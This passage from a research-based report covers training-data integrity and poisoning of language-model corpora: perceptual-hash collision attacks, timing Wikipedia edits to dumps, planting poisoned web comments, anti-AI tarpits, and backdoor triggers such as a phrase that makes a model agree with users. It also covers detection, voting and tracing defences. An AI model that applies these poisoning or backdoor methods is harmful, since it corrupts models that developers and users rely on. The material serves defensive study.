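| Attacker's picture | 130, 110, 125, 115 | 120 | 1010 |

To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their perceptual hashes and treats the pictures as a match if the count is below a threshold. A re-encoded copy can therefore match the original even though their SHA-256 digests differ.

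Perceptual hashes handle many ordinary changes well. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested PDQ, a hash function from Facebook, and found that it performed nearly perfectly on resized and converted pictures but much worse on rotated and cropped ones. A downloader who used PDQ for CC-3M would probably recover many of the 1.8 million changed pictures, but might miss some that websites had cropped for innocent reasons, as they sometimes do.

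The attacker's picture in the table also matches, even though it is flat grey and looks quite different from the original. With real hashes, an attacker can start from a poisoned picture and adjust it slightly until its hash matches the published one. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, list earlier studies that forced such matches on aHash, PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. According to *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022), people have also found unmodified public pictures that share a NeuralHash value by accident.

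Dataset publishers can't keep the hash function secret, because every downloader needs it. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes from the start, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these don't withstand deliberate attacks. Some poisoning methods also change a picture too slightly for people to notice. If the hash tolerates small changes, the poisoned picture may still match the original's hash, even if the attacker doesn't try to force a match.

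Recent work on stronger perceptual hashes mostly addresses evasion, in which an attacker alters a known picture so that it no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes based on neural networks. Attackers who knew the hash function succeeded in 98.6% of attempts on average, and a new defence reduced this to 11.8%. Evasion helps people upload banned pictures again, but someone poisoning a dataset needs to force a match, which the paper didn't test. The defence also involves altering each picture before publication, which a dataset's makers can't do to pictures on other people's websites.

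Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting quarantined pictures. A downloader could accept a changed picture if its perceptual hash is close to the original's and its domain has not changed owner, and discard the rest. This would recover much of the harmless material, and an attacker who buys domains would have to get past the ownership check as well as the hash comparison.

### Why archived pages also change

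In a study of 16,627 archived web pages from 17 public archives, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, even though archived pages are supposed to stay the same and so should be easier to check. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, reports these final results, which come from downloading each page 39 times over 14 months. The figures from Nelson, Weigle and colleagues in the debate over blockchains came from an early stage of the same study and were similar. About 40% of the pages had already changed by the second download, and 2,670 produced a different hash every time.

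Each hash covered the whole page, including its pictures, style sheets and scripts, so a change in any of these files would change the hash. The median page had 32 of them. If each of those files and the page's main text had an independent 1% chance of loading differently, the page's hash would change about 28% of the time.

The researchers left out the archives' banners and used the original text without rewritten links where they could. Several causes remained:

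- Scripts often load different files on each visit. A change in the set of files was the most common cause, although the researchers recorded only the first kind of change they found.
- When a page lacked a picture, the Internet Archive sometimes fetched it from the live web after a visitor requested it. The page was then more complete the next day and had a new hash.
- If an archive couldn't supply a particular capture, it often substituted the nearest one in time. One request for a page from August 2008 led to a different version from November 2009.
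- A security service used by one archive disguised email addresses in the pages it delivered, and the disguised text differed each time.
- Archives upgraded their software, moved to new addresses or failed to deliver files completely.

Aturban and colleagues conclude that, at scale, this constant change can be impossible to tell apart from malicious manipulation.

Stored WARC files avoid this problem because hashing them doesn't require running scripts or finding missing images. Most public archives don't let outsiders download these files, but Common Crawl does.

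Two archives' copies of identical page content can have different digests because one crawler may save the page compressed, while another saves it uncompressed or uses a different compression method. Investigators should decompress both copies before comparing them.

### Requests to delete published data

A dataset publisher may also have to change a snapshot deliberately. Copyright owners ask for their articles to be removed, and EU data protection law lets people demand that their personal data be erased in some circumstances. If the publisher complies, the old digests will no longer match the snapshot.

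One reason Common Crawl gives for not editing its old crawls is that nobody can edit published WARC files "without breaking their integrity", as its executive director writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools and indexes. But an AI developer who downloads the old files in bulk still receives the articles at those addresses.

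An investigation by The Atlantic found publishers' articles still in Common Crawl's archive and no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016, according to PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections*. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. Tobitt also describes Common Crawl's public list of opt-out requests, where a single entry covers more than 900 news websites.

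An edited file no longer matches its old digest, as Skrenta says, but Common Crawl could publish it as a new version with a new digest. The practical obstacle is the amount of work. If a publisher's 100,000 pages were scattered at random through the 100,000 files of a crawl, about 63,000 files would contain at least one of them. Common Crawl would have to rewrite all those files and update the index, which records where each page begins. Processing many requests together, perhaps once or twice a year, would be more efficient, though urgent cases couldn't wait that long.

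### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. The nonprofit LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

LAION found the links to remove by comparing hashes. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Stanford supplied another 3,114. LAION had computed hashes for the pictures in LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the poisoning research by Carlini and colleagues, so it could find 2,236 matching links without opening any of the pictures.

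LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But the number could be higher, since exact hashes miss a known picture that someone has resized or re-encoded. At least 1,089 of the matches came only from Stanford's short list, so checking only the two much larger lists would have missed nearly half of them.

LAION also removed links that might expose private information about children. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 such links. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but removed every link that matched the list.

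Anyone with the old dataset can compare it with the re-released one and see which entries were removed. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to abuse images, a record of the changes would have been a directory of those images. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries, using an automatic filter for unsafe content, so the illegal links make up only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

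LAION urged users to switch to the new version, but it can't replace every old copy. A fixity check against the old digests wouldn't flag these copies, because they still match if they are intact. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the image generators that had used LAION's data.

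### Recording a deletion without keeping the content

A publisher can handle deletions openly by giving each version of a dataset its own signed manifest. When items must be deleted, the publisher releases a new manifest and records in a public log that the old version is withdrawn, with the date, the number of deleted items and the general reason. Software that checks the log can then reject the old version even though its signature is still valid.

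With a Merkle tree, the publisher can also show that nothing else changed. Suppose document 6 in the earlier diagram of eight documents contains someone's home address. The publisher replaces the document with a short marker, such as "removed, privacy request", but keeps the original's hash, h6. An auditor receives h6, the marker and the three neighbouring hashes h5, h7-8 and h1-4. The auditor combines these three with h6 to get the old root, then with the marker's hash to get the new root. Since the same three hashes work in both calculations, the other seven documents must be unchanged.

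The auditor can't check the stated reason without seeing the document. An insider who had poisoned a dataset could delete the poisoned pages after the training run and call it a privacy request. Keeping h6 makes this riskier for the insider, because anyone who later finds an old copy of the page can prove it was in the dataset.

But a retained hash can also reveal personal data. If document 6 contained only a ten-digit phone number, an attacker could hash all ten billion possibilities and compare each result with h6, which would take ten seconds at a billion guesses a second. The publisher can prevent this by hashing every document together with its own long random number and destroying that number when deleting the document. Anyone who already has an old copy could still use the list of removed hashes to find exactly the items that somebody wanted erased. For sensitive material, the publisher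 may have to keep the list private or hide the deletions among many others, as LAION did.

Guessing won't recover a photograph from its SHA-256 digest, because there are far too many possible photographs, but a perceptual hash can reveal some of what the photograph shows. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. Given only a photograph's hash, the generator produced a rough portrait that often showed the person's hair colour, hair length and face shape. This worked to some extent for all four hash functions tested, though only on pictures of faces. They conclude that services should protect perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the original pictures.

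A publisher who wants to keep a deleted photograph out of future versions therefore has to balance detecting copies against protecting privacy. An exact digest reveals very little but will not match a resized copy. A perceptual hash matches more copies, but publishing it could expose the person who requested the deletion.

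## Data that was already poisoned when it was recorded

If someone poisons a document before anyone computes its digest, every later fixity check will pass. Suppose a vandal changes a Wikipedia article at 2:00 pm, a program copies the article into the regular dump at 2:20, and an editor undoes the change at 2:40. The live article is correct again, but the dump keeps the false version permanently. The dump's digests match, all its mirrors hold identical copies, and a signature from the publisher would be valid.

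### Edits timed for a snapshot

Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a dump. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers can succeed much more often by predicting when the dump will reach an article. In 2022, English Wikipedia started a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress live. Several programs copied the articles in order of ID number, which took almost a day. They ran at nearly the same speed each time, so they would reach an article about as many hours into one dump as they had in the previous one.

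Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. An attack fails if the edit comes too late for the dump, or so early that an editor reverts it before the dump captures it. To estimate how long bad edits last, the researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They conservatively estimated that an attacker with one try per article could get a malicious edit into the dump for 6.5% of articles.

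Nobody could poison that much of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and at a success rate of 6.5%, planting that many would take about 3,800 edits. Attackers could also try the same article repeatedly. The researchers made no edits, so the estimate has never been tested live, and Wikimedia has since introduced a new export format whose timing may differ.

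Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of the share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Dumps of smaller editions finish sooner, which makes their timing easier to predict.

Wikimedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. A malicious edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, so Wikimedia would copy almost 90% of the targeted articles without the edit, unless the attacker used several accounts to keep restoring it.

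### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on ordinary websites. Its method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment gets through each stage between the website and the corpus.

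They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They then replaced existing comments in their copies of the pages with poisoned ones and put the pages through the same kind of extraction and filtering as Dolma 3:

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |

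The chance of passing all three is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The last factor combines general rules about the text (28.8% of pages pass), a check for English (40.4% of those pass) and a quality classifier (47.1% of those pass). Removing duplicates made no difference.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to plant 250 documents. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, and an attacker can skip such pages. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. The real number could be considerably higher, because many sites block automated comments or require a login, and the crawler has to revisit the page while the comment is still there. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites.

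They also trained models on text that promoted one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, versus 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, the gap shrank to under three percentage points. A planted opinion may therefore fade, although Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived similar training.

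### Output from anti-AI tools

Some website owners already deliberately feed false text to AI crawlers. A crawler tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of computer-generated pages. A service called Poison Fountain gives website owners plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes to show to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for the output of such tools at addresses disclosed on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents from three addresses in the crawls of January to June 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and nearly all the others came from a tarpit called Nepenthes.

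The researchers also searched 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus built from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page. This is about the number to expect, since the crawl it came from held 34 Nepenthes pages and FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of such pages.

Poison Fountain's code gets past filters much more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the published filters of StarCoder2, a code model, and 93.6% of the files passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. They also checked a sample by hand and found mistakes, such as reversed logic or calls to functions that don't exist, in 66.5% of the code files. StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so the test applies only if somebody uploads the faulty files there.

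These findings show that deliberately bad data reaches real crawls, but not that it has harmed a model. The researchers trained no models on it, and a few hundred pages of scattered mistakes among billions of pages would probably have no noticeable effect. An attacker who used the same route for carefully designed poison would be a bigger concern.

### Defences that examine the data or the model

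Fixity checks ignore what a document says, so finding this kind of poison requires other methods. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts them by whether they work before, during or after training:

| Defence | Stage | How it works | Practical for pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filters | Before | Remove text or code that looks badly written | Yes, already routine |
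| Duplicate removal | Before | Keeps one copy of repeated text | Yes, already routine |
| Outlier detection | Before | Flags items that differ from the rest | Unproven |
| Partitions with a vote | During | Trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes the majority answer | No |
| Backdoor scanning | After | Searches the finished model for signs of a trigger | Yes, because the cost depends on the model and not the corpus |
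| Tracing | After | Estimates which training items caused a behaviour | Only for a short list of suspects |

Quality filters sometimes remove a lot of poison, but mostly by accident. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the filters of DCLM, another open corpus, kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but they also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format. C4's filters kept 50.8% of the poisoned text. Small changes in format can also defeat a filter. When the researchers imitated the layout of one tarpit, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, compared with 16.4% when they left out the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

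Filters that use a trained classifier are no better at detecting false statements. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

Removing duplicates works against attackers who reuse the same text. One blogger's home-made tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes generate fresh text for each page, and removing duplicates would have eliminated 16 of their 525 captures. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, from changelogs to forum answers, so removing duplicates would probably fail against those too.

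Outlier detection assumes that poison looks unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this assumption on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, using three statistical detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The detectors were set to flag 2% of the examples, matching the true share of poison, but most configurations found none of it. The poisoned examples read like ordinary mathematics problems. False alarms would be a further problem at web scale, since flagging 2% of the August 2026 Common Crawl would mean discarding or examining 43 million pages.

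#### Training on partitions with a vote

Voting is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the answer that most models give. Each altered item is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 480 of 500 models choose one answer and 20 choose another, an attacker who alters 229 items can narrow the vote to 251 against 249 but can't change the result. In general, k altered items can't change the result if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

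Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy learned from 100 of the 50,000 training examples, and the copies voted on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to change the result of the vote. In another experiment, with only 20 models, voting reduced the success rate of actual attacks from as much as 48% to under 6%.

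Getting an answer from all 500 models took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would be faster but would require far more hardware. All 500 models also started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote, much as a shared software flaw can affect every replica in an archive.

Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean pretraining all 500 models separately, each on 0.2% of the text. This might work well against an attack with 250 documents, since about 90% of the models would see at most one of them. But models trained on so little text would be much less capable, and few developers would accept that.

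#### Searching the model for a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that normally says the capital of Peru is Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a trigger phrase without being given it. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model with formatting symbols from its chat template, which often makes it repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether any short piece of this text draws unusual attention from the model and makes its answer unusually predictable, which are both signs of a trigger.

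According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, and that it needs the model's weights. A customer who can only use a model online therefore has to rely on the developer to run the scan.

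The scanner can also fail if the model has not memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models respond differently to prompts that resemble the trigger.

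In one test, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when users praised Harry Potter enthusiastically. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. It scored 0.78, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.18 for a random one. On a backdoor triggered by a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. The method also requires a model known to be clean and test prompts close enough to the trigger to provoke a reaction. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, for comparing such methods.

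#### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Once someone notices a model misbehaving, they can use tracing methods to look for the training documents responsible. One common approach estimates how the model's answer would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several methods on fine-tuned models with backdoors, ranking the training items by how suspicious they looked. With one of the better methods, about a third of the top 5% were poisoned, compared with 11% in a random ranking. This gives an investigator some leads, although most of the flagged items are clean.

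The estimates can also be misleading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered people who deliberately manipulate the scores. Calculating a score for every document in a pretraining corpus also takes roughly as much computation as a pass through the training data, so investigators need to narrow the search some other way first.

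### Comparing and correcting dated snapshots

Fixity records can help narrow the search for poison, because text that looks normal may still have an unusual history. Suppose a developer has digests for each paragraph of a Wikipedia article in three successive dumps. One paragraph has digest A on 1 June, B on 20 June and A again on 1 July. Somebody evidently changed the text and somebody else restored it, so the 20 June version deserves a closer look. A digest of the whole article would be less useful, since an unrelated edit elsewhere would also change it.

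Wikipedia's public edit history can show who made a change and why an editor reversed it. Ordinary web pages rarely have such a history, so earlier crawls may be the only evidence. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating new comments as riskier than older text. But most new comments are innocent, many pages appear in only one crawl, and the comparison won't reveal poison that was on the page from the beginning.

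A publisher can also delay a snapshot to give editors time to find bad edits. Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikimedia freeze a copy of each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. It should ignore changes by anyone else, because an attacker could otherwise wait until the last minute and delete good text. Wikimedia could publish one fixity manifest for the frozen copy and another for the corrected one, with a list of the corrections. Anyone with both copies could then confirm that nothing else had changed.

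Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave about 10% of malicious edits in the frozen copy. These figures only cover edits that somebody eventually reversed, so they don't include false statements that nobody noticed. Waiting would also help less for articles with few readers and languages with few editors.

Common Crawl can't easily adopt this remedy. It has no editors who know what each of two billion pages should contain, and website owners may legitimately rewrite a page completely between crawls. After a release, it could still publish notices about bad pages, and developers could match those notices to their own copies by URL and capture time.

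A page's address and capture time are often more useful than its digest for finding poisoned data. Poison Fountain writes a new response to every request, so the digest of one poisoned page won't help find the next. Zhang and colleagues found its output by looking up its addresses in Common Crawl's index. Blocking those addresses would keep out future pages from them, but not similar text that other websites pass on under their own names.

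### One incident, from discovery to rebuild

Detailed records are most valuable when someone finds poisoned data after training. Suppose a user reports in December that a company's newest model recommends a "repair tool" from an unfamiliar website whenever someone asks about a certain accounting program. The company built the model's training data from the August crawl and kept a manifest and processing records for every step.

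Staff search the training text for the website's name and find 300 documents. The processing records link each document to a page in a WARC file and list the page's address and capture time. The WARC files still match the digests the company recorded when it downloaded them, so nobody has altered them since then. Repeating the extraction produces the same text, which rules out tampering during that step. The poison must have been in the files when the company received them.

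Zhang and colleagues did something similar with real data, comparing archived pages with the hashes in Common Crawl's index. They also matched the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to its original capture using timestamps, which agreed to the second.

The 300 pages are old blog posts with new comments. The April crawl contains 210 of these pages without the comments, so the comments on those 210 appeared between April and August. The comments come from 12 user names. A search for these names finds another 60 documents that praise the tool without naming the website, for a total of 360.

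Next, the company checks which models were trained on these documents. Its manifests list the shards used in each training run, and the processing records list the documents in each shard:

| Model | Training data | Bad documents |
|---|---|---|
| Spring model | April crawl | 0 |
| Main autumn model | August crawl | 360 |
| Small autumn model | August crawl with stricter filters | 90 |

The company can keep offering the spring model as far as this attack is concerned. It withdraws the main autumn model and any versions customers have fine-tuned from it. It also withdraws the small model until it has tested it, because although 100 documents weren't enough to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiments, this attack is different. Without the manifests, the company would have to suspect all three models.

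To rebuild the corpus, the company removes the 360 documents. It also has to check the deduplication records, because the original process may have kept a page with a bad comment and rejected an earlier, clean copy. Any such clean copies should go back in. If the corpus has 10,000 shards and the bad documents are scattered at random, about 350 shards need rewriting. The other 9,650 should keep their old digests, so an auditor can confirm that the company changed nothing else.

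Retraining is the expensive part, because the company would probably have to repeat almost the entire run. It would need to restart from the last checkpoint before the model trained on a bad document, and since the documents were shuffled before training, the first of the 360 probably came very early. In a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's training, it would come at around step 224 on average. More training on clean text would cost less, but it might not remove the behaviour, just as it failed to remove the agent backdoor.

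The rebuild also tests the company's explanation. If it uses the same code, settings and random seed, the new training run will differ from the old one mainly in the missing documents. If the new model no longer recommends the tool, the 360 documents were very probably the cause, and that change is much stronger evidence than a score from a tracing method. If the new model still recommends the tool, some of the poison is still in the corpus, perhaps in comments posted under other names, and the new manifest lists those documents in the same way as the rest.
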